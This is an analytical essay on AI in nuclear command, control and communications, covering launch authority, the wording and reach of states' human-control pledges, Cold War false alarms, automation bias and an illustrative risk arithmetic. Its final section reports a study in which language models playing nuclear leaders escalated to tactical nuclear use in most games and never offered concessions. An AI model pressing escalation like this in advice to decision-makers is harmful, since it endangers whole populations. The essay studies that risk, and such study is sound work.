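# Why states restrict AI in nuclear command and control, and whether the restrictions can be trusted

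## How a nuclear launch is decided and where AI can enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people that carry warning of an attack to a state's leaders and their orders to its nuclear forces. The United States is replacing much of its NC3, which dates largely from the Cold War, while artificial intelligence is advancing quickly and armed forces are adopting it for other work. In response to concerns about AI in these systems, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Here, “official limit” means any public statement, policy or law by which a state restricts what machines may do in its nuclear forces.

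It is less clear why governments adopted these limits. Automation might start a war by mistake, so a state that fears such a war has good reason to restrict it. But leaders and military organisations also have their own reasons to keep machines out of decisions they now make. Weighing these explanations requires knowing who makes the decisions in NC3 and how much software already influences them.

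### Who can order a launch

In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. The Congressional Research Service explains that military leaders can advise the president, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. This power rests largely on policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put into writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

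Russia's system also serves a single decision-maker, the president (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). In the United Kingdom the prime minister decides, and also writes "letters of last resort" that tell the captains of missile submarines what to do if all communications fail. In France the president decides. China publishes little about its procedure, but outside accounts generally place the decision with the top Communist Party leadership, acting through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

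### Always and never

Every nuclear force must ensure that its weapons always fire when the rightful authority orders it, even with headquarters destroyed and networks failing, and never fire otherwise, whether through accident, error or unauthorised use. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call this the "always/never" requirement and note that its two halves oppose each other.

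Making nuclear weapons more certain to launch when ordered tends to make a wrongful launch harder to prevent, and vice versa. In the 1960s the United States developed a rocket that would broadcast launch codes if its leaders could no longer transmit orders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can still direct nuclear operations, under classified procedures, if the command centres on the ground stop working. Such arrangements make retaliation more certain but add a way an order might go out wrongly. Locks and double checks guard against misuse but add steps that can fail or take too long. Sole presidential authority is also, at least partly, a safeguard against misuse. *Who Can Start Nuclear War* (Dumbacher) counts it among the measures that keep rogue commanders from launching on their own.

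AI could help meet the "never" demand by filtering out false alarms, and the "always" demand by repairing a network under attack. But in the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), a public event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that software that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time may be good enough for many jobs but cannot meet a standard of always and never. His percentages were illustrations, not measurements. The objection is strongest where nobody checks the software's output before acting on it.

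### One decision, from detection to launch

The United States publishes far more about its procedures than any other nuclear-armed state, so the American chain has to stand as the example.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it in mid-flight. Hays traces computers' role in sorting this data from the radar-processing machines of the 1950s to satellites of the 1970s whose software picked missile plumes out of background clutter. AI can improve this sorting, though human operators still interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it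 is a missile. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for telling missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings.

An alarm from one kind of sensor should not be enough to confirm an attack. The United States therefore relies on two independent sources of warning that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, an approach officials call dual phenomenology (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Sunlight glinting off a cloud may fool an infrared satellite, but it leaves no radar track. Software collates the data, and officers judge whether an attack is under way. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi argues that while detecting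 a launch is a technical problem, deciding whether it is a threat depends on political and military context that such software may lack.

If the warning holds up, officials pass it upwards through a series of secure conference calls. They assess the sensor data in the early calls, then move to a missile attack conference as the evidence gets stronger. The calls link the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, the military command responsible for US nuclear forces. A missile from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the US coast takes perhaps half that. The steps before and after the decision use some of this time, so the president might have under 10 minutes to hear the evidence and choose, according to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. Those estimates apply if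 the president wants to launch on warning, which means ordering retaliation on sensor evidence before enemy warheads arrive. The president can also wait, since US submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike.

In these conferences, people discuss information that machines supply. Plans for AI at this stage fall under decision support, meaning software that filters warning data, drafts options or recommends action but does not authorise it. Hays imagines tools that simulate an adversary's reactions in near real time during a crisis. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Supporters expect better tools to give leaders more time to think, though software cannot guarantee that leaders will use the time that way.

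The president then chooses an option. A military aide carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. If time permits, the president can ask Strategic Command to draw up an alternative. Planners already use computers to prepare these options. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to keep target lists current as intelligence arrives, although they consider targeting a less likely use than warning or decision support.

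The president then authenticates the order by reading out codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The codes prove to officers at the Pentagon that the order comes from the right person, but have no bearing on whether it is wise. Hays suggests possible uses of AI in this step, such as spotting anomalies in the authentication process, but cites no deployed system.

To transmit the order, the Pentagon's command centre turns it into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it over several routes at once. Satellites and radio links carry it to bombers and missile silos. Aircraft trailing long antennas relay it at very low frequencies that penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive it without surfacing. AI could reroute traffic around jamming or a cyberattack faster than any human operator. It could also do harm even if it controls no weapons. One medium risk Hays lists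 is a network that reconfigures itself and accidentally cuts out key decision-makers.

Crews in silos, submarines and aircraft carry out the order. They check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two operators must independently confirm the order and act on it, and no one person knows enough to complete the procedure. Electronic locks called permissive action links keep most US weapons unusable until the correct code arrives. These locks are meant to slow the process, and Hays points out that AI built for speed would work against them. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

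### In, on and out of the loop

The terms used in debates about machines in this chain come from conventional weapons. Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop when a weapon system "require[s] human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. A human on the loop supervises a system that selects and attacks targets by itself, and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without either kind of control. For nuclear forces, in the loop means that the system cannot take an action until a person authorises it, and on the loop means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

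The American launch procedure puts people in the loop at several points, from the president down to the two operators in a silo. The term "in the loop" fits warning software less well, because a program may discard a radar track as debris before anyone has seen it. Nobody authorises each deletion, and at best an operator supervises the program. A government could therefore truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop for every launch, while much more loosely supervised software determines which evidence reaches that human.

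People who are formally in control of a system can also have little control in practice. In the CSIS debate, Scharre gave the example of the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its operators were nominally in charge, but they did not understand the highly automated system they were running. Patriot crews face different threats and rules from nuclear crews, so the case shows one way human control can fail but is not evidence of how often this would happen in NC3.

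### How much AI is there now?

Experts disagree about whether nuclear command and control already uses AI, partly because they define AI differently. Sarah Mineiro, Scharre's opponent in the CSIS debate of January 2025, said that missile-warning sensors and the certified US attack-assessment system already use it. Eight months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who knows military AI well, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into NC3. Mineiro used a definition from US law that covers machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations towards goals set by people, which arguably includes much of the signal processing of past decades. She also told her audience that she was probably exaggerating a little for the sake of debate. Mishra and Reiner, in *Artificial Intelligence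 in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, likewise treat AI in nuclear systems as decades old and reserve "novel" for the newer models.

There is little public evidence about the newer models. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that their integration has begun, based on official priorities and the work that OpenAI and Anthropic do with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. The work those companies have disclosed involves research and risk evaluation rather than command systems. Hays finds no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026) describe nuclear operations as a lower priority for AI at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some activity in NC3 cybersecurity.

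Because of secrecy, some uses of AI may not be publicly known, especially outside the United States. China has a simpler system with little Cold War hardware to work around, which Saltini and colleagues think would let it deploy new technology quickly. Public information as of 2026, however, shows old automation throughout the warning system and newer machine learning in development around it, with no sign of AI authorising anything. Shanahan worries more about AI's indirect influence. AI in ordinary intelligence systems can influence the assessments that reach a president, who may not know that AI had any part in them.

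### Why a rival cares about the motive

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first, in peace or in a crisis. Automation can damage it even if nothing malfunctions. Shanahan thinks stability could suffer if a state were merely perceived to be considering less human oversight of nuclear decisions. A government that limits automation to preserve stability fears that a malfunction, or a rival's fear of one, might start a war.

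Institutional interests are the authority, budgets, autonomy and reputation that leaders, armed services, ministries and legislatures want for themselves. Much of each is at stake in NC3, so a president, a general and a congressional committee can each have something to lose from automation, whether or not it makes war more likely. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising the American system at $154 billion for 2025 through 2034, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of some 250 separate systems across the services and commands. In its defence act for 2014, Congress created a council to oversee leadership communications, including NC3. In 2018 the defence secretary made Strategic Command the single operational commander for NC3.

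A rival government cannot inspect the software behind another state's official limit on AI, so it has to estimate whether that state would keep the limit in a crisis. That depends on what the state gains by keeping it. If its leaders fear accidental war, the limit ought to cover warning software as well as the launch order, because a false alarm can also start a war. They might abandon the limit, however, if they came to fear that a surprise attack would kill them before they could retaliate. Leaders who only want to keep the decision in their own hands would keep the limit on the final order whatever the rival did, but might care little about AI in warning software. Either motive could produce the same wording in a policy document, so a rival that relaxes its own forces because of that wording is relying on a guess about the motive.

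## What the official limits forbid and what they leave free

Governments published their limits on AI separately, in different forums and for different audiences, and the wording varies a good deal. Some texts cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Others also cover the warning and advice that inform that decision, or the steps that carry it out.

### The texts and their legal standing

The table lists the main texts by date. Most quotations come from the Arms Control Association's collection. The Russian quotation uses the English version in Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article on nuclear diplomacy. Several texts were written for meetings of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and whose members review it every few years.

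| Date | Text | Key words | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | UK Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Policy |
| July 2022 | UK, US and French working paper for the NPT Review Conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint statement |
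| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Policy |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' statement |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US defence authorisation act, section 1638 | AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Law |
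| 2025 | French report for the 2026 NPT Review Conference | Refers back to the 2022 working paper | Statement |
| November 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Policy |
| February 2026 | India, at the Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement |
| By April 2026 | Russian report for the 2026 NPT Review Conference | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Statement |
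| May 2026 | US report for the 2026 NPT Review Conference | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Statement |

Only section 1638 is law, and it is mild. Congress declared a policy and wrote that AI "should not" compromise a principle. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 went further and would have denied government money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. The clause that the Arms Control Association quotes from section 1638 contains no spending ban. The quotation also omits some words that may add to what the section protects, so this reading applies only to the part about human actions.

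The British strategy, the American posture review and the Chinese white paper are policy documents, which a government can replace without asking its legislature. The Trump administration has left Biden's 2022 review in place without endorsing all of it. The Pentagon's policy chief said in March 2026 that the administration would not write a new one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. Biden's review is still the latest, but the May 2026 report is better evidence of what the current administration accepts.

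The remaining texts are statements. In the 2022 working paper, three governments spoke only for themselves, and the wider treaty membership never adopted it. Biden and Xi's sentence comes from official accounts of their meeting, and neither country signed an agreement on it. The report that France (2025) submitted notes the 2022 commitment under a heading on control over nuclear weapons. The deterrence chapter of France's July 2025 strategic review, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), does not mention AI.

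*Messages from Moscow* says its author had seen no earlier Russian statement like the one on human involvement in Russia's report. The Russian report calls this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. The commander of Russia's missile forces had sounded less absolute in December 2024. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the AI his forces were introducing for routine work was not yet fully understood. That objection is to today's technology, and a better system might overcome it.

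In a submission to the United Nations, Pakistan supported "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. The submission backs a rule for everyone more than it describes Pakistan's own procedures. As of October 2025, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

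The 2026 Review Conference might have turned some of these separate statements into common language, but its members failed to reach consensus, Flatoff, Liang and Clarke (2026) reported in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. The final draft had already weakened its references to human control and the risks of AI, according to ICAN France (2026), the French arm of a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to revise its nuclear employment guidance to put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. If the new guidance calls for more options, planners will have more reason to let software help draft them.

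### How far back each limit reaches

Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the American procedure, that decision is the single moment when the president chooses an option. The affirmation doesn't cover anything that comes before, including the satellite data, the officers' judgement that an attack is under way and the list of options. It also doesn't cover anything that comes after, from the coded message to the missile crew's actions.

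The wording of the 2022 American posture review, "all actions critical to informing and executing", covers far more of the chain than the Biden-Xi sentence. It includes warning, attack assessment and advice about options, which inform the president's decision, and authentication, transmission and launch, which execute it. Suppose a program mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack and the president, believing it, orders retaliation. The order would comply with the Biden-Xi sentence because a human decided to use nuclear weapons. Under the posture review, the United States would also have to show that a person was in the loop when the program's output became a warning.

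The extra protection from the longer wording depends on what counts as "critical". Su and colleagues found that states have not yet specified which actions the word covers. An American official could call the final attack assessment critical but treat the sorting of radar tracks as routine data processing, even though the assessment relies on the tracks kept after sorting.

It is also unclear how early "informing" begins. Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, check and select targets for nuclear plans long before any crisis, and the defense secretary approves the plans. A president who chooses from these plans in ten minutes is relying on years of earlier choices. The limit covers peacetime planning software if those choices count as informing the decision, but not if "informing" starts with the first alarm.

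The two American executive texts, unusually, cover the decision to stop using nuclear weapons as well as the decision to start. "The decision to use" alone might cover every strike or only the first. If it covers only the first, a president could order that strike and leave software to manage the follow-up strikes, and a rival that wanted a ceasefire might find that nobody was deciding whether to continue.

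The Pentagon has defined "in the loop," but "human control" has no agreed definition, so the two terms are not interchangeable. Su and colleagues point out that one country may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop while another takes it to mean a human on the loop. In December 2024, Russia objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the phrase has no clear definition in international law. Pakistan used the same phrase to state the principle it supports.

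China's sentence raises a different problem because it does not mention nuclear weapons. The white paper calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for human control over "all relevant weapons systems", to prevent unauthorised actions. These presumably include nuclear missiles, but a warning radar is not obviously a weapons system. The paper's passage on nuclear policy does not mention AI. It describes a highly centralised command, in which units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, and says China is improving its early warning and rapid response.

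India's phrase, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", could cover more than the decision to launch. In 2003 India's cabinet committee on security reviewed the readiness of the country's nuclear forces, the targeting strategy for a retaliatory attack and the procedures for different stages of alert. All of these involve decisions regarding nuclear weapons, so the phrase arguably covers them, but it may equally have been shorthand for launch decisions.

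None of this wording requires a state to keep AI out of its nuclear systems. Britain promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which allows for such use. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in NC3 in 2025, the Ministry of Defence replied that research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way. Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023) draws partly on confidential talks among experts from the five NPT nuclear powers. She found that all five powers valued AI for early threat detection and decision support. They also all supported keeping humans in the loop, though she could not tell how far they meant the same thing by it.

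### The American wording in 2022 and 2026

The Arms Control Association describes the May 2026 report as reaffirming the earlier American policy. Most of the changes are indeed cosmetic.

| October 2022 | May 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "In all cases" | "in all cases" | None |
| "maintain a human 'in the loop'" | "retain" a human "in the loop" | None |
| "for all actions critical to informing and executing" | "for informing and executing" | Could widen or narrow the limit |
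| "decisions by the President" | "the President's decisions" | None |
| "to initiate and terminate" | "to initiate or terminate" | Clearer that the limit applies to each decision separately |
| "nuclear weapon employment" | "nuclear weapons employment" | None |

The exception is that the 2026 text drops the words "all actions critical to", which were in the 2022 text. On one reading, this widens the limit, because officials can no longer exempt an action by deciding that it is not critical. Even sorting radar tracks would then need a human in the loop, because it helps to inform the president.

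But the 2026 sentence also omits "all actions", which may matter more. In 2022 the government committed to having a person in the loop for every critical action, so a human check on the warning could not make up for the lack of one on the strike options. The 2026 sentence calls for a human in the loop in the overall process of informing the decision. One officer signing off the attack assessment might satisfy it, however much unsupervised software had worked on the data beforehand or on the options afterwards.

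An official could have cut the phrase just to shorten the sentence, and the May report keeps both "informing" and "executing", which someone trying to weaken the policy would have had good reason to drop. But the 2026 version is still a looser promise, and it would make it easier for a Pentagon lawyer to defend a heavily automated warning system.

### Five systems under nine wordings

The differences are easier to judge by applying the limits to specific systems. The five below are simplified, and only the existing warning software closely resembles a real system.

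- **Warning classifier:** AI sorts sensor tracks into missiles and harmless objects, and discards the harmless ones before an officer sees them. Officers assess the rest.
- **Option drafting:** software drafts and ranks strike options, and the president picks one. No planner checks the list first.
- **Retargeting:** the president orders a strike on a mobile missile launcher. The launcher moves, and software assigns the weapon a new target without asking anyone.
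- **Launch without contact:** communications with the leadership fail, sensors report nuclear explosions, and a machine launches missiles with no further human act.
- **Three-minute approval:** software concludes that an attack is under way and recommends reporting it to the president. An officer has three minutes to approve the recommendation.

The entries below are based on the ordinary meaning of the words, not on any government's ruling. France's report shares a row with the working paper it refers to.

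| Text | Warning classifier | Option drafting | Retargeting | Launch without contact | Three-minute approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK strategy, 2022 | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed |
| UK, US and French paper, 2022; French report, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear |
| US posture review, 2022 | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
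| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed |
| US section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Indian statement, 2026 | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |
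| US report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed |

A state has to comply with every text it has endorsed. The British strategy would permit the warning classifier, for example, but the United Kingdom also endorsed the 2022 working paper, which might forbid it.

Launch without contact is the easiest case, though a determined government could still argue that a human made the decision on the day the leader switched the system on. This defence has some force against the Biden-Xi sentence, which concerns only the decision. It is much weaker against the American texts, which also cover execution. Section 1638 protects the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, so somebody would need to act even on a standing order. For China, the entry relies on both the white paper's sentence about human control and its account of units obeying the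 Central Military Commission. Britain's letters of last resort also deal with lost communications, but a submarine captain, not a machine, reads the instructions and acts on them.

Retargeting is the only one of the five systems that some texts forbid and others do not. The 2022 posture review forbids it on any sensible reading, since choosing what a nuclear weapon will hit is critical to executing the order, and the Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" has a human operator select the target. The 2026 report is less clear, because it requires a human in the loop for executing the decision but no longer for every critical step, and the crew that launches the missile is a human in that loop. Whether the Biden-Xi wording forbids retargeting depends on whether changing the target counts as a new decision. Section 1638 is also unclear, because the crew still takes a positive action but no longer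 knows what it will destroy.

The warning classifier might discard a real missile before an officer sees it, whereas a false alarm would at least reach the officers, who could check it against a second type of sensor. The longer American, British and French wording would forbid the classifier if its sorting counts as critical, but the three governments have not said whether it does. The option-drafting software raises the same question, although the president sees the options it drafts and cannot see any it left out.

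The three-minute approval shows how little a human in the loop might do. The American texts allow it because the term requires only that the system wait for a person's authorisation. The 2022 working paper calls for "control and involvement", and a critic could fairly argue that the officer is involved without being in control. Russia's reference to human "judgment" is open to the same objection. Su and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which operators gradually come to treat a machine's suggestions as their own conclusions. A short deadline would leave little time to resist it.

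Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a way to measure the difference. They begin with an initial error, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and map the safeguards that might stop it. Backup systems may correct the data automatically. If they fail, operators may check the original source. If both fail, the false threat moves up the chain and becomes the basis for strike recommendations. The chance of disaster from that error is the chance that every safeguard fails.

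Suppose, for illustration, that the software reports one false attack a year, the backup systems miss one error in 100, and the officers' mistakes are unrelated to the backup systems' misses. If officers with time to check also miss one in 100, a false report reaches the president about once in 10,000 years. If officers with three minutes approve nine out of ten false reports, it happens about once in 110 years. Both cases have a human in the loop, and the American limits treat them alike.

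Saltini and Pan would rather states agree on a maximum risk, and suggest keeping the chance of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year. They concede that such probabilities may be impossible to calculate with confidence, and human behaviour under pressure is among the hardest parts to estimate. Still, their proposal exposes a gap in the existing limits, which all require a person to be present or in control somewhere but set no standard for how often that person, or the software advising them, may be wrong.

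The nine wordings agree only in forbidding a machine to launch nuclear weapons without an order. None clearly forbids a classifier, software that drafts options, or an approval given in three minutes. They mostly leave decision support to each government's discretion, and all five NPT nuclear powers see the most use for AI there. A president could comply with all nine and still order a nuclear strike because a program had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack.

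## How concern for strategic stability would produce a limit

A program that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack can start a war only if people believe its warning. They are more likely to believe it if they have little time to check or have learned to trust the machine. If a rival's leaders think this software might set off a launch by mistake, they have a reason to strike first in a crisis, or at least to put their forces on alert. The software may then flag that alert as preparation for an attack. A government that feared this sequence would restrict automation to interrupt it.

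*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two ways a state can escalate without meaning to. In accidental escalation, a malfunction, human error or loose control over its forces causes an act the state never intended. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts on purpose but does not know that it is crossing a line the other side cares about. A strike in response to a false warning fits neither definition neatly, since the president means to launch and is mistaken only about whether the country is under attack. Horowitz and his colleagues know of no war that began by accident, so the evidence about false warnings comes from near misses.

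### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The screens took their data from computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and the airborne command post took off without the president. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate. A technician had mistakenly put a training tape that simulated a full-scale attack into a live NORAD computer.

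The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. Either way, the fault lay in NORAD's computers, not in a sensor. In the same account, an officer phoned and woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when the warning turned out to be false. The date of the officer's call is uncertain, and it may have come during one of the 1980 alarms.

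On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused screens to show 2 incoming missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects government records. Bomber crews again began to man their aircraft. The numbers made no sense as an attack, which alerted the operators to the error. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, listened in on the Pentagon's conference call and described it as "eerie". After three incidents in May and June, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious, the National Security Archive reports.

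The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from new early-warning satellites. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer in the bunker outside Moscow that received their data. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he could not yet be sure. He later said that he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted such a new system, and that ground radars had picked up nothing. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Most of the detail comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine.

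They might well have been inclined to believe it. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was to avoid missing signs of a coming nuclear strike. Senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that the West would strike first in 1983 under cover of a NATO exercise.

None of these systems used machine learning, and the faults were quite different. In 1979 the check came from other machines, the satellites, so human judgement alone did not catch the error. In 1980 and 1983 people noticed that the reported attack was not one a sane enemy would launch. That check would not have worked on the 1979 training tape, which simulated the sort of attack planners expected. We also can't tell from the record how often people fail to catch such errors, because a single failure might have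 meant nuclear war.

### How often is an alarm real?

Marshall Shulman, then a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 incident that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence". Nuclear attacks are extremely rare, so an alarm is much weaker evidence of one than the quality of the equipment suggests.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack, which the system would very probably detect, and ten false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

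(0.99 × 1/1,000,000) ÷ (0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 1/100,000) ≈ 9 percent

Even with a system that misses only one attack in a hundred, a leader who launched on every alarm would start a war by mistake about ten times out of eleven. The table shows that this result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row changes only the assumptions listed in it.

| Assumption | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
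| As above | 9% |
| One false alarm a year | 0.04% |
| One false alarm in a million days | 50% |
| Chance of attack that day is one in 1,000 | 99% |
| A second, independent system of the same quality must agree | 99.99% |
| The second system must agree, but a shared fault triggers both on one day in a million | 49% |

With one false alarm a year, only about one alarm in 2,800 would be real. The American rate in 1980 was higher, with three incidents in two months.

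The two rows with a second system show why the United States insists on two types of sensor. If their errors are unrelated, they almost never give a false alarm on the same day, so an alarm from both is very strong evidence of an attack. A fault that affects both systems removes most of this benefit, even if it occurs only once in 2,700 years. Software that merges satellite and radar data could introduce such a fault. Although the sensors would still use different physics, one bug or one training tape could make both systems show the same false attack.

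The crisis row complicates the argument that leaders should distrust alarms, because an alarm deserves belief if war really is likely. But nobody can measure the chance of an attack on a particular day, so leaders have to guess it from intelligence and their own fears. A Soviet leader in 1983 who put the chance at one in 1,000 when it was really one in a million would have been 99 percent sure that an alarm was real, when he should have been only 9 percent sure. AI used in ordinary intelligence work could cause the same mistake by making an attack look more likely than it is.

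### Deference and the shortage of time

Automation bias causes errors both when people act on a machine's bad advice and when they do nothing because it gave no alert. The warning classifier described earlier makes the second kind of error more likely, because nothing prompts an officer to look for the tracks it has discarded.

Better software does not necessarily solve this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A warning officer may watch software sort satellites and debris correctly every day for years. If it then reports an attack, the officer will have seen it be right many times and perhaps never wrong, though the daily sorting is weak evidence of how it performs on something as rare as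 an attack.

Kahn and her co-authors tested whether military training helps. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at ten aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether they were friendly. In most rounds the cadets then received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022.

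The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested. The public made no such distinction. In the easier rounds, where they could have checked the answer by eye, they followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials.

This is encouraging for anyone relying on trained officers to catch a machine's mistakes, but the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who can identify an aircraft have good reason to ignore bad advice about it, whatever they have learned about AI. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference. A missile-warning officer also has no aircraft to look at and must rely on data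 that software has already processed.

Time pressure makes this worse. The satellite check in 1979 took six minutes. An officer with three minutes to approve a warning, as in one of the hypothetical systems above, would have had to decide before the check could show that the warning was false. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave even less time for human judgement, and that leaders under stress may trust machines known for sounding confident when wrong.

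*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a hypothetical extreme case in which there are no people in the chain between the sensors and the president. The president would then have no independent way to tell whether the system's recommendation was sound.

### Language models in simulated crises

If software drafts options for a president, the kind of options it tends to favour matters. Researchers have begun testing for such tendencies in large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

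The best-known experiment is *AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne (2026) of King's College London. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither side knew the other's choice until both had moved.

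At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadline was a fixed last turn after which the losing side could not recover, so it resembles imminent defeat in a war more than the ten minutes a president has to respond to an alarm.

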